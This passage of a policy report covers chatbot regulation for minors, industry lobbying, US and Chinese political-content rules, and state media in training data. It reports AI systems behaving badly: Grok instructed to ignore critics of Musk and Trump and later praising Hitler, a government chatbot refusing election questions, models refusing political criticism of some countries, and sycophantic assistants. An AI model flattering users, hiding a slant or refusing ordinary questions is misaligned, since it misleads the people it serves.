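Newsom wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely. A coalition led by CCIA had made much the same argument. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the bill's failure on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* also describes aggressive lobbying by technology groups. Lobbyists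 may have persuaded Newsom, but he could also have reached the same conclusion independently from the bill's text.

Suppose children send a chatbot a million messages a day and it gives a harmful reply to one in a million. Its developer can foresee about one harmful reply a day. Under a strict reading of AB 1064, the developer would have to block children from using the chatbot, however good its safeguards were. A law that required "reasonable measures" would let the developer keep serving them. The objection was therefore serious, although lawmakers could have addressed it by changing the standard.

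### OpenAI turns from opposing to shaping

OpenAI's lobbyists opposed Common Sense Media's bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organizations then proposed competing ballot measures on chatbots and children. In January 2026 they merged the measures into one, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, prevent emotional dependency and stop targeting advertising at children (Common Sense Media, 2026).

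A company that expects voters to pass a strict law has good reason to help write a milder one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a ballot measure backed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to OpenAI "writing its own regulations", and the advocacy group Children Now found numerous loopholes in the measure and limits on enforcing it. The two backers put the measure on hold, and legislators used it as a starting point for a new bill, SB 1119. The committee notes that both supporters and opponents of the bill preferred the ordinary legislative process.

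Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT coached him. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

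A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow. Its president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed such laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. These donations show that developers and their leaders disagree about regulation and are willing to spend heavily to influence it. But the donations concern AI law in general, so we can't tell from them how much anyone spent to influence rules for chatbots.

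### How Adam's Law changed

The committee's account of the bill in July 2026 can be compared with the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Bill in July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Prevent validation that boosts use and impairs a child's judgment | Take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| Simulated romance | No separate rule | Take reasonable measures against it |
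| Advertising in chats | No product ads | Labeled ads allowed, based on interests the child expresses in that session |
| Child at risk | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk of harm | If self-harm is an imminent threat, notify a linked parent or offer quick access to a crisis line |
| Outside audits | Every year, with the full report going to the attorney general | By 2029 and then every two years, with a summary going to the attorney general |
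| Companies with revenue under $500 million | Same audits | No audits before 2032 |
| Lawsuits by families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, for some violations only |
| Default time limits | One hour per session, two hours a day | The same |

Trade associations had complained in July about the audits, the lawsuits and the definition of sycophancy, and legislators changed all three. They kept the fixed time limits, though TechNet had objected to those too. The rule on simulated romance instead favored child-safety groups, which had asked for something like it. These groups had pointed to a bill that New York's legislature passed in 2026, which built on the language of AB 1064, so AB 1064 still influenced later bills despite its veto.

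Some of the late changes came on Friday, August 28, three days before the final vote. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor that week, and that Friday's amendments narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. OpenAI's letter supporting the bill is dated the same day as the amendments. The timing would be consistent with a bargain, but it doesn't show who asked for which change.

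The letter, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), praises the audits, age checks and limits on targeted advertising, but does not mention the time limits. It also defends ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which the law turns off for children under 16 unless a parent turns it on. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with many of the safeguards the letter praises, ten days earlier, so it was partly endorsing what it already did, like the British companies that pledged what they were already delivering. But unlike a pledge, the law also binds OpenAI's competitors and prevents OpenAI from quietly dropping the safeguards later.

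Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, but the signed text exempts it only partially. A company that bars children must still either check ages or apply the children's protections to everyone, and it must publish a description of how it complies. The partial exemption seems reasonable, since break reminders for children are of little use on a service that bars them.

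Exemptions are more worrying when they apply to products that children use. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. California's definition of a companion chatbot already excludes video game characters and standalone voice-activated devices. A child could form an attachment to either, although a narrow definition also keeps the law from covering every household appliance that talks.

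Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's special duties toward minors. TechNet had complained that the two laws set different standards for the same situations. The repeal has no starting date of its own, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The new duties don't begin until July 1. For those six months, California law would apparently not require break reminders for children, though the suicide protocol will stay in force.

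### Are the companies' objections reasonable?

CCIA's coalition gave several examples of how hard AB 1064 would be to follow. If a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, an assistant that puts accuracy first will say no. Ordinary advice about healthy eating might encourage an eating disorder the child hasn't mentioned. These examples are good arguments against requiring accuracy in every conversation with a child, but not against a rule on sexual conversations. The industry also asked for clearer terms but did not fully get them. The signed law forbids flattery "disproportionate to the context", which a company might find just as hard to interpret as "excessively sycophantic".

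TechNet argued in 2026 that it was too early for a second law because companies would not start sending the state their annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027. Legislators did have little evidence of how well SB 243 was working, but TechNet had opposed that law, which created the reporting requirement. If children are being harmed, the harm would continue while legislators waited for evidence.

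Small companies may find compliance harder than OpenAI does. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said yearly risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. Legislators responded by delaying audits for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This delay distinguishes Adam's Law from the 2009 tobacco law, whose costly approval process helped large companies keep out small ones. Startups must still assess risks and check ages, so the law could give OpenAI some advantage.

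Another concern, raised by the industry and others, is adults' freedom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 partly because an early version restricted features designed to increase use by adults as well as children. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify the restriction. Adam's Law places few restrictions on adults, but a company may choose to give everyone the children's protections instead of checking ages. An adult who doesn't prove her age could then face a two-hour daily limit. Oakland Privacy, another advocacy group, wanted the law to protect all users, so privacy advocates don't agree on this either.

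### The White House accord

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors before they know the standards.

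Audits under the accord will start much sooner than those under Adam's Law, which gives existing chatbots until 2029, so voluntary promises can take effect faster than legislation. But California requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury and lets prosecutors seek fines from companies that break the law, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces only embarrassment.

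Two bills in Congress would have gone much further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would have banned AI companions for minors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI. AI companies would rather hire auditors than stop work, but so would almost any business. The accord's known commitments also concern how companies manage risk, not how an assistant should treat a lonely or gullible user. The accord is therefore weaker evidence about chatbot rules than the Californian bills.

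### How close is the likeness?

The AI industry most resembles the food and alcohol industries in its influence on the details of rules. Industry groups helped remove audits from SB 243, and when audits returned in Adam's Law, legislators delayed them and made them less frequent. But the trade associations also opposed mild disclosure rules, and OpenAI eventually supported a binding law with time limits and financial penalties. This fits the broader pattern in which companies accept a rule, binding or not, if it costs them little. No internal documents like the tobacco companies' are available to show what AI companies hoped to gain.

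The rules that companies accepted protect children, who probably bring in much less subscription revenue than adults do. Adam's Law limits flattery of a 15-year-old but not of her mother, who may be paying $20 a month and asking whether to quit her job. A bill that restricted flattery of paying adults would be a better test of developers' preferences. A developer could oppose such a bill out of respect for adults' freedom or concern for its own revenue. A proposal that assistants be candid by default, but let adults choose a more flattering style, could help separate these motives. Since adults would remain free to choose, a developer that still objected would probably be worried about its revenue.

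## How do governments and parties press on the politics of AI assistants?

Politicians in both American parties have supported limits on what chatbots may say to children. They agree much less on what an assistant should tell adults about elections, race or climate change. American officials have tried to influence those answers through government purchases, threats of legal action and a chatbot of their own, while China regulates them directly. Governments can also affect an assistant without meaning to, because developers train it on text that governments have shaped.

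### The case against hidden slant

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures got Black Vikings and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that would be historically inaccurate. It apologized and suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. President Trump used the episode, without naming Google, to justify his July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

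Users caught that mistake because they knew roughly what Vikings looked like. Someone who asks whether rent control lowers rents usually doesn't know the answer. She sees one reply, in private, and can't tell whether the developer trained the model to prefer it. A newspaper reader knows the paper's reputation and can buy a different one. Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a model that had a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or no slant. Participants moved toward the model's slant even when it went against their own party.

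In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this concern a legal argument in a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that because AI companies advertise their products as accurate and helpful, users reasonably expect an assistant to pursue the goals they give it. A company that secretly trains it to pursue another goal therefore illegally deceives them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would not treat ordinary errors caused by technical limits as deception. A company could also train its assistant to pursue any goal if it told users prominently enough.

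The FTC added that more than 90 percent of users do not check an assistant's answers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces this figure to a magazine column about Anthropic's research, so it is secondhand. But the experiment with sponsored e-books also suggests users need protection, since few people could tell what the assistant was promoting.

This argument is strong, and it would apply equally to a conservative slant or to an assistant that quietly steers travelers to expensive flights. But to enforce a rule based on it, officials would need a way to recognize an answer without a slant.

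### What would a neutral assistant do?

Three civil liberties groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), replied that developers have no unaltered model to return to. A model's first training reflects whatever people happened to write, and every later step requires the developer's judgment. The groups accept that a particular factual claim can be right or wrong, but they object to calling a model's behavior as a whole accurate or inaccurate.

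People who ask for a neutral assistant may want quite different things:

| Meaning of "neutral" | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Compare factual claims with the evidence | Facts alone can't settle whether abortion should be legal |
| Balanced | Check whether an answer presents each side fairly | A false claim can get the same standing as a true one |
| Equal treatment | Compare answers to mirrored requests from left and right | The two requests may deserve different answers |
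| Seen as fair | Ask people from both parties to rate answers | People may call an accurate answer slanted |
| Silent | Count refusals | Users don't get the facts they asked for |

An accurate assistant will say that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election when a user asks who did. If it gives equal space to the claim that fraud decided the result, it becomes less accurate. Some of Trump's supporters may consider the accurate answer biased. A refusal would offend fewer people, but it would leave the user's question unanswered.

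Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, measured whether people saw assistants as fair. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left, although Republicans saw a larger slant. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted to the left, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its assistant Grok as "truth-seeking". They rated Google's the least slanted. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

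These ratings are good evidence that the complaint isn't confined to one party. But they measure impressions, and averages can mislead. On a scale from −10 (very left) to 10 (very right), an answer that Democrats rate 4 and Republicans rate −4 averages a neutral 0, although neither group considers it neutral. An answer that Democrats rate 0 and Republicans rate −6 averages −3 and looks biased, even if every word of it is true. The same party loyalties that affect how people judge nudges probably also affect how they rate answers.

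OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones from either side, and checked the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. The company reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal prompts produced more bias in its models than conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

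A month later Anthropic published a test of equal treatment. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay opposing it, and judged whether the two answers showed the same effort and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic used Claude as the main grader, which could have favored its own models, but it checked the scores with a rival's model and still ranked two competitors' models above its own. Grok scored well here, but the public rated it poorly in the earlier study. The difference may partly reflect different versions of Grok, but the tests also measured different things.

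### Conditions on government purchases

Trump's July 2025 order applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. In December, White House budget director Russell Vought issued instructions for carrying it out in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04. New contracts must require "truth-seeking," which means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also require "ideological neutrality," which means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

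Few people would object to either principle as worded. But Public Knowledge and its partners point out that the 2025 order also lists ideas the administration considers ideological, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If an official asked a model whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would mention experiments in which employers replied less often to otherwise identical résumés when the names were common among Black Americans. An agency that followed the list might object to this answer even though it satisfies both principles.

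Vought's memo mostly requires documents. Agencies must obtain at least a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Developers already publish much of this. If an agency needs more, it can ask for the model's system instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a state or foreign government. The agency should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

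A purchasing rule is milder than a law because a company can give up the sale, but it can still affect people outside the government. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from federal contracts, and officials dislike how its assistant answers some questions. A separate federal version would cost $10 million a year. Changing the assistant for everyone would cost almost nothing but lose $4 million a year in sales to customers who dislike the change, so the developer would change it for everyone. If the lost sales were $30 million, it would build the federal version instead. Separate system instructions are much cheaper than a separately trained model, so the effect on ordinary users depends on which of these the government requires.

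The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed its own contract clause in June 2026. The clause drew more than 75 comments by August, and many of the objections had little to do with politics. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, thought it irrational to hold a seller responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia warned that the clause would exclude freely downloadable models, because their publishers often have no contract with the government and could not meet the clause's conditions. A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

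These companies have an interest in lighter duties, but the objection about control is reasonable because a reseller can't inspect how another company trained a model. If GSA insists on such guarantees, large developers that control their own models could gain an advantage over sellers of open ones, much as the 2009 tobacco law favored established products. Yet Microsoft also objected to the clause, and OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending open models.

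### The threat of a deception charge

The FTC's proposal reaches further, because the agency can investigate companies that sell nothing to the government. Trump had ordered the agency to write it, and both remaining commissioners voted for it. He had removed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the agency's announcement (2026) that the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI.

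The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal on August 31, 2026. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, without creating new legal duties. But the threat of enforcement can change a developer's behavior without a lawsuit. Suppose a developer sees a 5 percent chance that one kind of answer will lead to an investigation, which would cost $20 million in legal fees and bad press even if the developer won. The expected cost is $1 million. If softening the answer would lose less than $1 million in revenue, the developer has reason to soften it, whether or not the answer is accurate.

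Critics on the left and right made much the same objection. Public Knowledge and its partners called the proposal viewpoint discrimination, because the FTC's examples of distortion are a developer correcting "historical injustices" and one pursuing "so-called 'equity'". They said they would object just as strongly if a later commission accused companies of suppressing accuracy about vaccines or climate science. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

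The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state laws threaten free speech but rejected its solution. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) pointed out that Americans disagree about what counts as balanced, so any answer on gun rights or immigration will disappoint millions of them. They expected companies to follow the views of whichever administration is in power. They also doubted the claim of deception, because the companies in the cases the FTC cites as precedents hid fees or made medical claims without evidence, while a promise to be "useful and reliable" is too vague to test.

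Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, compared the proposal with the FTC's failed 1978 plan for children's advertising and objected that it doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. His criticism of the evidence is fair, but consumers rarely notice a hidden slant, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that nobody has been misled.

The option to disclose a political slant is the best answer to the free speech objection. A developer could openly sell a progressive or conservative assistant, and the FTC would not object if customers understood what they were buying. Arnold & Porter expects disputes over how often a company must repeat such a notice and what it must cover. Disclosure may protect users less than the FTC hopes, since labels had no clear effect on people's choices in the e-book experiment, but disclosure is still easier to justify than letting officials decide which answers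 are true.

Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the FTC's examples of suspicious conduct include changing answers in response to political or public pressure. A developer that quietly changed its answers to satisfy the FTC would fit that description. The agency could avoid this problem by bringing cases only when a company's own documents show that it pursued a hidden goal, as the tobacco companies' documents did.

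State officials and members of Congress have also applied pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He objected that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that this might break consumer protection law. Microsoft got a letter even though its assistant had reportedly refused to rank the presidents. That October, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, complained that Google's open model Gemma had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her. She called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed the model from a public testing site within days.

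In 2024, five state election officials, most of them Democrats, wrote to Musk because Grok had given voters false information about ballot deadlines. xAI then had Grok direct people with election questions to an official voting website. The officials, like Blackburn, were objecting to a false statement, and correcting it was easy to defend. Bailey objected to an opinion that users had asked for, and no factual correction could have satisfied him.

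### Colorado's law

Much of the FTC's proposal concerns a law that Colorado passed in 2024. It was the first broad American law against "algorithmic discrimination", and it covered AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Suppose an employer buys a tool that predicts which applicants will do a job well, and it recommends fewer women than men. A developer that feared liability might quietly adjust the scores. The FTC argues that this would deceive the employer, who paid for the best available predictions, and that obeying a state law would be no defense.

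This could happen, but the original scores may not have been accurate. If the developer trained the tool on past decisions by managers who underrated women, adjusting the scores could make them more accurate. The developer could also tell the employer about the adjustment, and then nobody would be deceived. The FTC's theory is therefore strongest against a law that required secret changes. Arnold & Porter note that rules against discrimination can arguably coexist with honest disclosure.

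The FTC was also helping some companies fight state rules. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its law. The Justice Department joined xAI's side 15 days later, and three days after that a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. In May the legislature replaced it with a revised law, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. The FTC thinks the new law raises many of the same concerns. xAI and the federal government wanted the same result, but the timing doesn't show that either persuaded the other. The original law also had other opponents, including many Colorado businesses.

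### The government's own chatbot

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok and helps people find federal services. Reporters soon found that the chatbot contradicted the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) describes tests in which it answered that fraud had not changed the 2020 result, that humans cause most recent global warming, and that the Constitution bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice.

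While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began to refuse some of these questions. It also declined to answer whether Congress had impeached him or a jury had convicted him. The next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and got a reply that the chatbot did not offer "political commentary, including election results" (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026). A colleague in Arkansas asked too and got the answer that Biden had won. By that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot also kept contradicting Trump on other subjects, rejecting his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst in American history.

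The headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House for the refusals, but the reporting does not establish who or what caused them. Officials may have changed the system instructions, but David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested innocent explanations to Lotz. Questions about the election may be close to the model's limit for what counts as political, so it answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may also apply the limit differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one refusal could have reached many people.

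The refusals began within hours of embarrassing news reports, so it is plausible that the chatbot's instructions were changed. The original answers returned a day later, which suggests that any such change was temporary or badly made. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's rules. Publishing the system instructions, with the date of each change, would largely settle what happened. Vought's memo already lets agencies ask their suppliers for such instructions.

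A government may choose what its own website covers, and a passport renewal service doesn't need to discuss elections. But if the site excludes politics, it would make sense to refuse every political question. Consistency will matter more from early 2027, when the administration plans to let people complete applications on the site, including for Medicare, because a person who depends on the chatbot for benefits can't easily switch to a competitor.

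### China's content rules

China openly regulates what AI assistants say about politics. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power or national unity. They must also pass a security assessment before launching services that could influence public opinion.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies can show that they comply. A company must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its assistant should refuse, and the assistant must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on. The company must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the assistant should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the assistant may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. The 5 percent limit prevents developers from avoiding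 trouble by making the assistant refuse all political questions. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

These rules also matter abroad because Chinese companies make many of the best models that anyone can download. Outsiders can sometimes undo the restrictions by retraining a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of China's DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Most people who download a model don't have the money or skill to retrain it.

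### State media in the training data

A government can influence assistants it has no power to regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies, five of them about China, to trace how this can happen.

| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched a public Chinese training dataset for text matching state-coordinated media | 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total |
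| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of such media | Models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases |
| 3 | Trained a small open model further on 6,400 news articles scripted by the state | Its answers favored the Chinese government more than before almost 80% of the time |
| 4 | Asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and English | Human judges found the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time |
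| 5 | Repeated the comparison on several models with questions from real users | The same pattern |
| 6 | Compared answers in English and the local language about 37 countries | Local-language answers favored the government more where the press was less free |

State text is common in training data partly because it is free. Newspapers increasingly charge readers or block developers from copying their articles, while governments want their messages to spread. In the first study, the matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would miss most of the copies.

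None of the six studies is decisive alone. Chinese writers might praise their government more than English writers do even without state control, which would also explain the fourth study's results. The third study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because scripted articles changed the model more than other Chinese news on the same subjects and dates. But that model had seen little Chinese before, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and it covers only countries that are home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. Some of the models tested are now old, although Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models that were current when the paper appeared.

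The researchers think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Governments controlled their media long before language models existed. Now that they know this control affects assistants, they have another reason to exercise it.

By contrast, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online speech, found in July 2026 that ten commercial models, taken together, refused requests for political criticism more often for countries that punish such criticism. It tested the models with seven kinds of request, such as pamphlets and limericks, written in English as if by a user in Australia. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump or King Charles, but not one criticizing the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

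The Board could not determine why. Slanted training data seems to explain less here than in the study by Waight and colleagues, because these requests were in English and that study found the strongest effects in Chinese and languages with similar scripts. Companies may have wanted to avoid legal trouble, or a model may have learned from news reports that criticizing the Thai king is dangerous. That caution could protect someone in Bangkok but does not help a protester in Brisbane. Neither the Board nor Waight and colleagues found that a government had deliberately tampered with a model.

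### How companies and their owners responded

Developers have mostly responded by promising neutrality and publishing tests of it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was trying to remove the bias. That August, as part of a legal settlement, it hired Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, as an adviser on political bias. He had sued Meta because its assistant falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

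Anthropic published its test of Claude's political even-handedness a month after David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, publicly attacked the company. It had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the pressure may have affected when it published more than how Claude behaved. Whatever the motive, these tests could benefit users as long as outsiders can repeat them. Anthropic released its test publicly, which makes that easier.

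The clearest changes in political direction have come from an owner. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed a new employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and it began publishing them.

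In June, Musk objected when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called the answer "objectively false" and promised to fix it. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologized, blamed an update that had made Grok imitate users' extremist posts, and removed the instruction. *The New York Times* tested successive versions and found that the changes between May and July had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions.

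Later that month the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Trump signed his order against ideological bias nine days later. An agency that applied the order consistently would have had good reason to ask xAI about the instructions it had just withdrawn.

Outsiders could connect some of Grok's behavior to particular instructions because xAI had published them, but they can't inspect its training in the same way. In June 2025 Musk said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting what he considered errors, and then train a new model on the result. A slant introduced through training data would not appear in any published instructions.

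## How alike are regulators and AI developers?

When Elon Musk disliked one of Grok's answers, his company could rewrite the chatbot's instructions without asking anyone outside, whereas a legislature that wants people to drink less soda has to debate a bill in public and pass it. But the company and the legislature both steer the choices of people they mostly don't know, often claim to do it for those people's good, and stand to gain or lose from the result.

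| | Government regulators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for mistakes? | Mostly the people under the rule | Mostly users, and sometimes the people around them |
| Can people leave? | Rarely, unless they move or evade the rule | Usually, though they may lose their history |
| How fast is feedback? | Months or years | Days for ratings, much longer for effects on users' lives |
| What does feedback reward? | Votes, budgets and the support of organized groups | Users' approval, continued use and revenue |
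| How visible is the steering? | Laws are public, but people may not notice a default | Users see the answers but not the training |
| How many people does one decision reach? | A city or a country | Up to a billion people in many countries |
| Who can lobby? | Any organized group, especially industries | Business customers, advertisers, governments and owners |

Developers get feedback much faster than governments do. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update three days after finishing the release, whereas Cook County took about two months to repeal its soda tax. But within days, a developer can learn only whether users like an answer. Finding out whether the answer was good for them may take as long as finding out whether a pension rule works.

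Glaeser conceded that governments could have an advantage in learning if they spread the cost over enough people. Developers benefit from scale too. If correcting a fault earned a company one cent a year from each of a billion users, it could spend up to $10 million a year on the correction. But an advertiser or government that persuades one company can also reach all of its users. Such persuasion is harder to trace than lobbying of the American government, because a business customer can ask a developer for a setting without leaving a public record. Lobbying often produces public letters and meeting records, which is how we know what insurers and mutual funds wanted from the 2007 rule on default funds.

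### Leaving and voting

Developers can reply that dissatisfied users are free to leave. A user who switches to a rival assistant worth $100 a year more to her gets the whole $100. In the earlier example of rational ignorance, a voter with $100 at stake could expect to gain only a hundredth of a cent by voting correctly, so the user has a million times as much reason to find out which option is better. A market can also serve people who want different things, while an election produces one policy for everyone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models this possibility by letting providers set different conversation rules for different users.

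Competition can help even when no developer wants exactly what its users want. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults AI models owned by rival drug companies. Suppose company A values each prescription at the benefit to the patient, plus $10 if the doctor chooses drug A, and company B does the same for drug B. The average of their values adds $5 to each drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted combination of the companies' goals is close to the user's, competition can serve her nearly as well as a model that shared her goals. In one version of the proof, she tests all the models and then uses only the best.

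The proof works only because the companies are biased in different directions. If both companies instead gained $10 from every flattering answer, the average would also favor flattery by $10, and no other weighting would remove the bias. The doctor must also be able to judge how well off each model would leave her. A user who mistakes flattery for good advice will pick the wrong model no matter how carefully she tests them.

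Users also can't leave over practices they don't know about. In a survey of 1,999 American users, Zou (2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*) found that more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60 percent did not know whether their own assistant's developer trained on those conversations.

### Do users reward flattery?

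If users prefer flattery, competition rewards that mistake, much as elections can reward the pleasant false beliefs Caplan describes. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, who mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

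Other experiments suggest this preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. In separate tests, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions.

| Version of the assistant | Accuracy when challenged | How users rated it |
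|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | About the same as the sycophantic versions |
| Told to agree strongly | 8.7% | About the same as with no special instructions |

Users penalized the most accurate version but gave no extra credit for extreme agreement. The quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions, but with about 50 writers per group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

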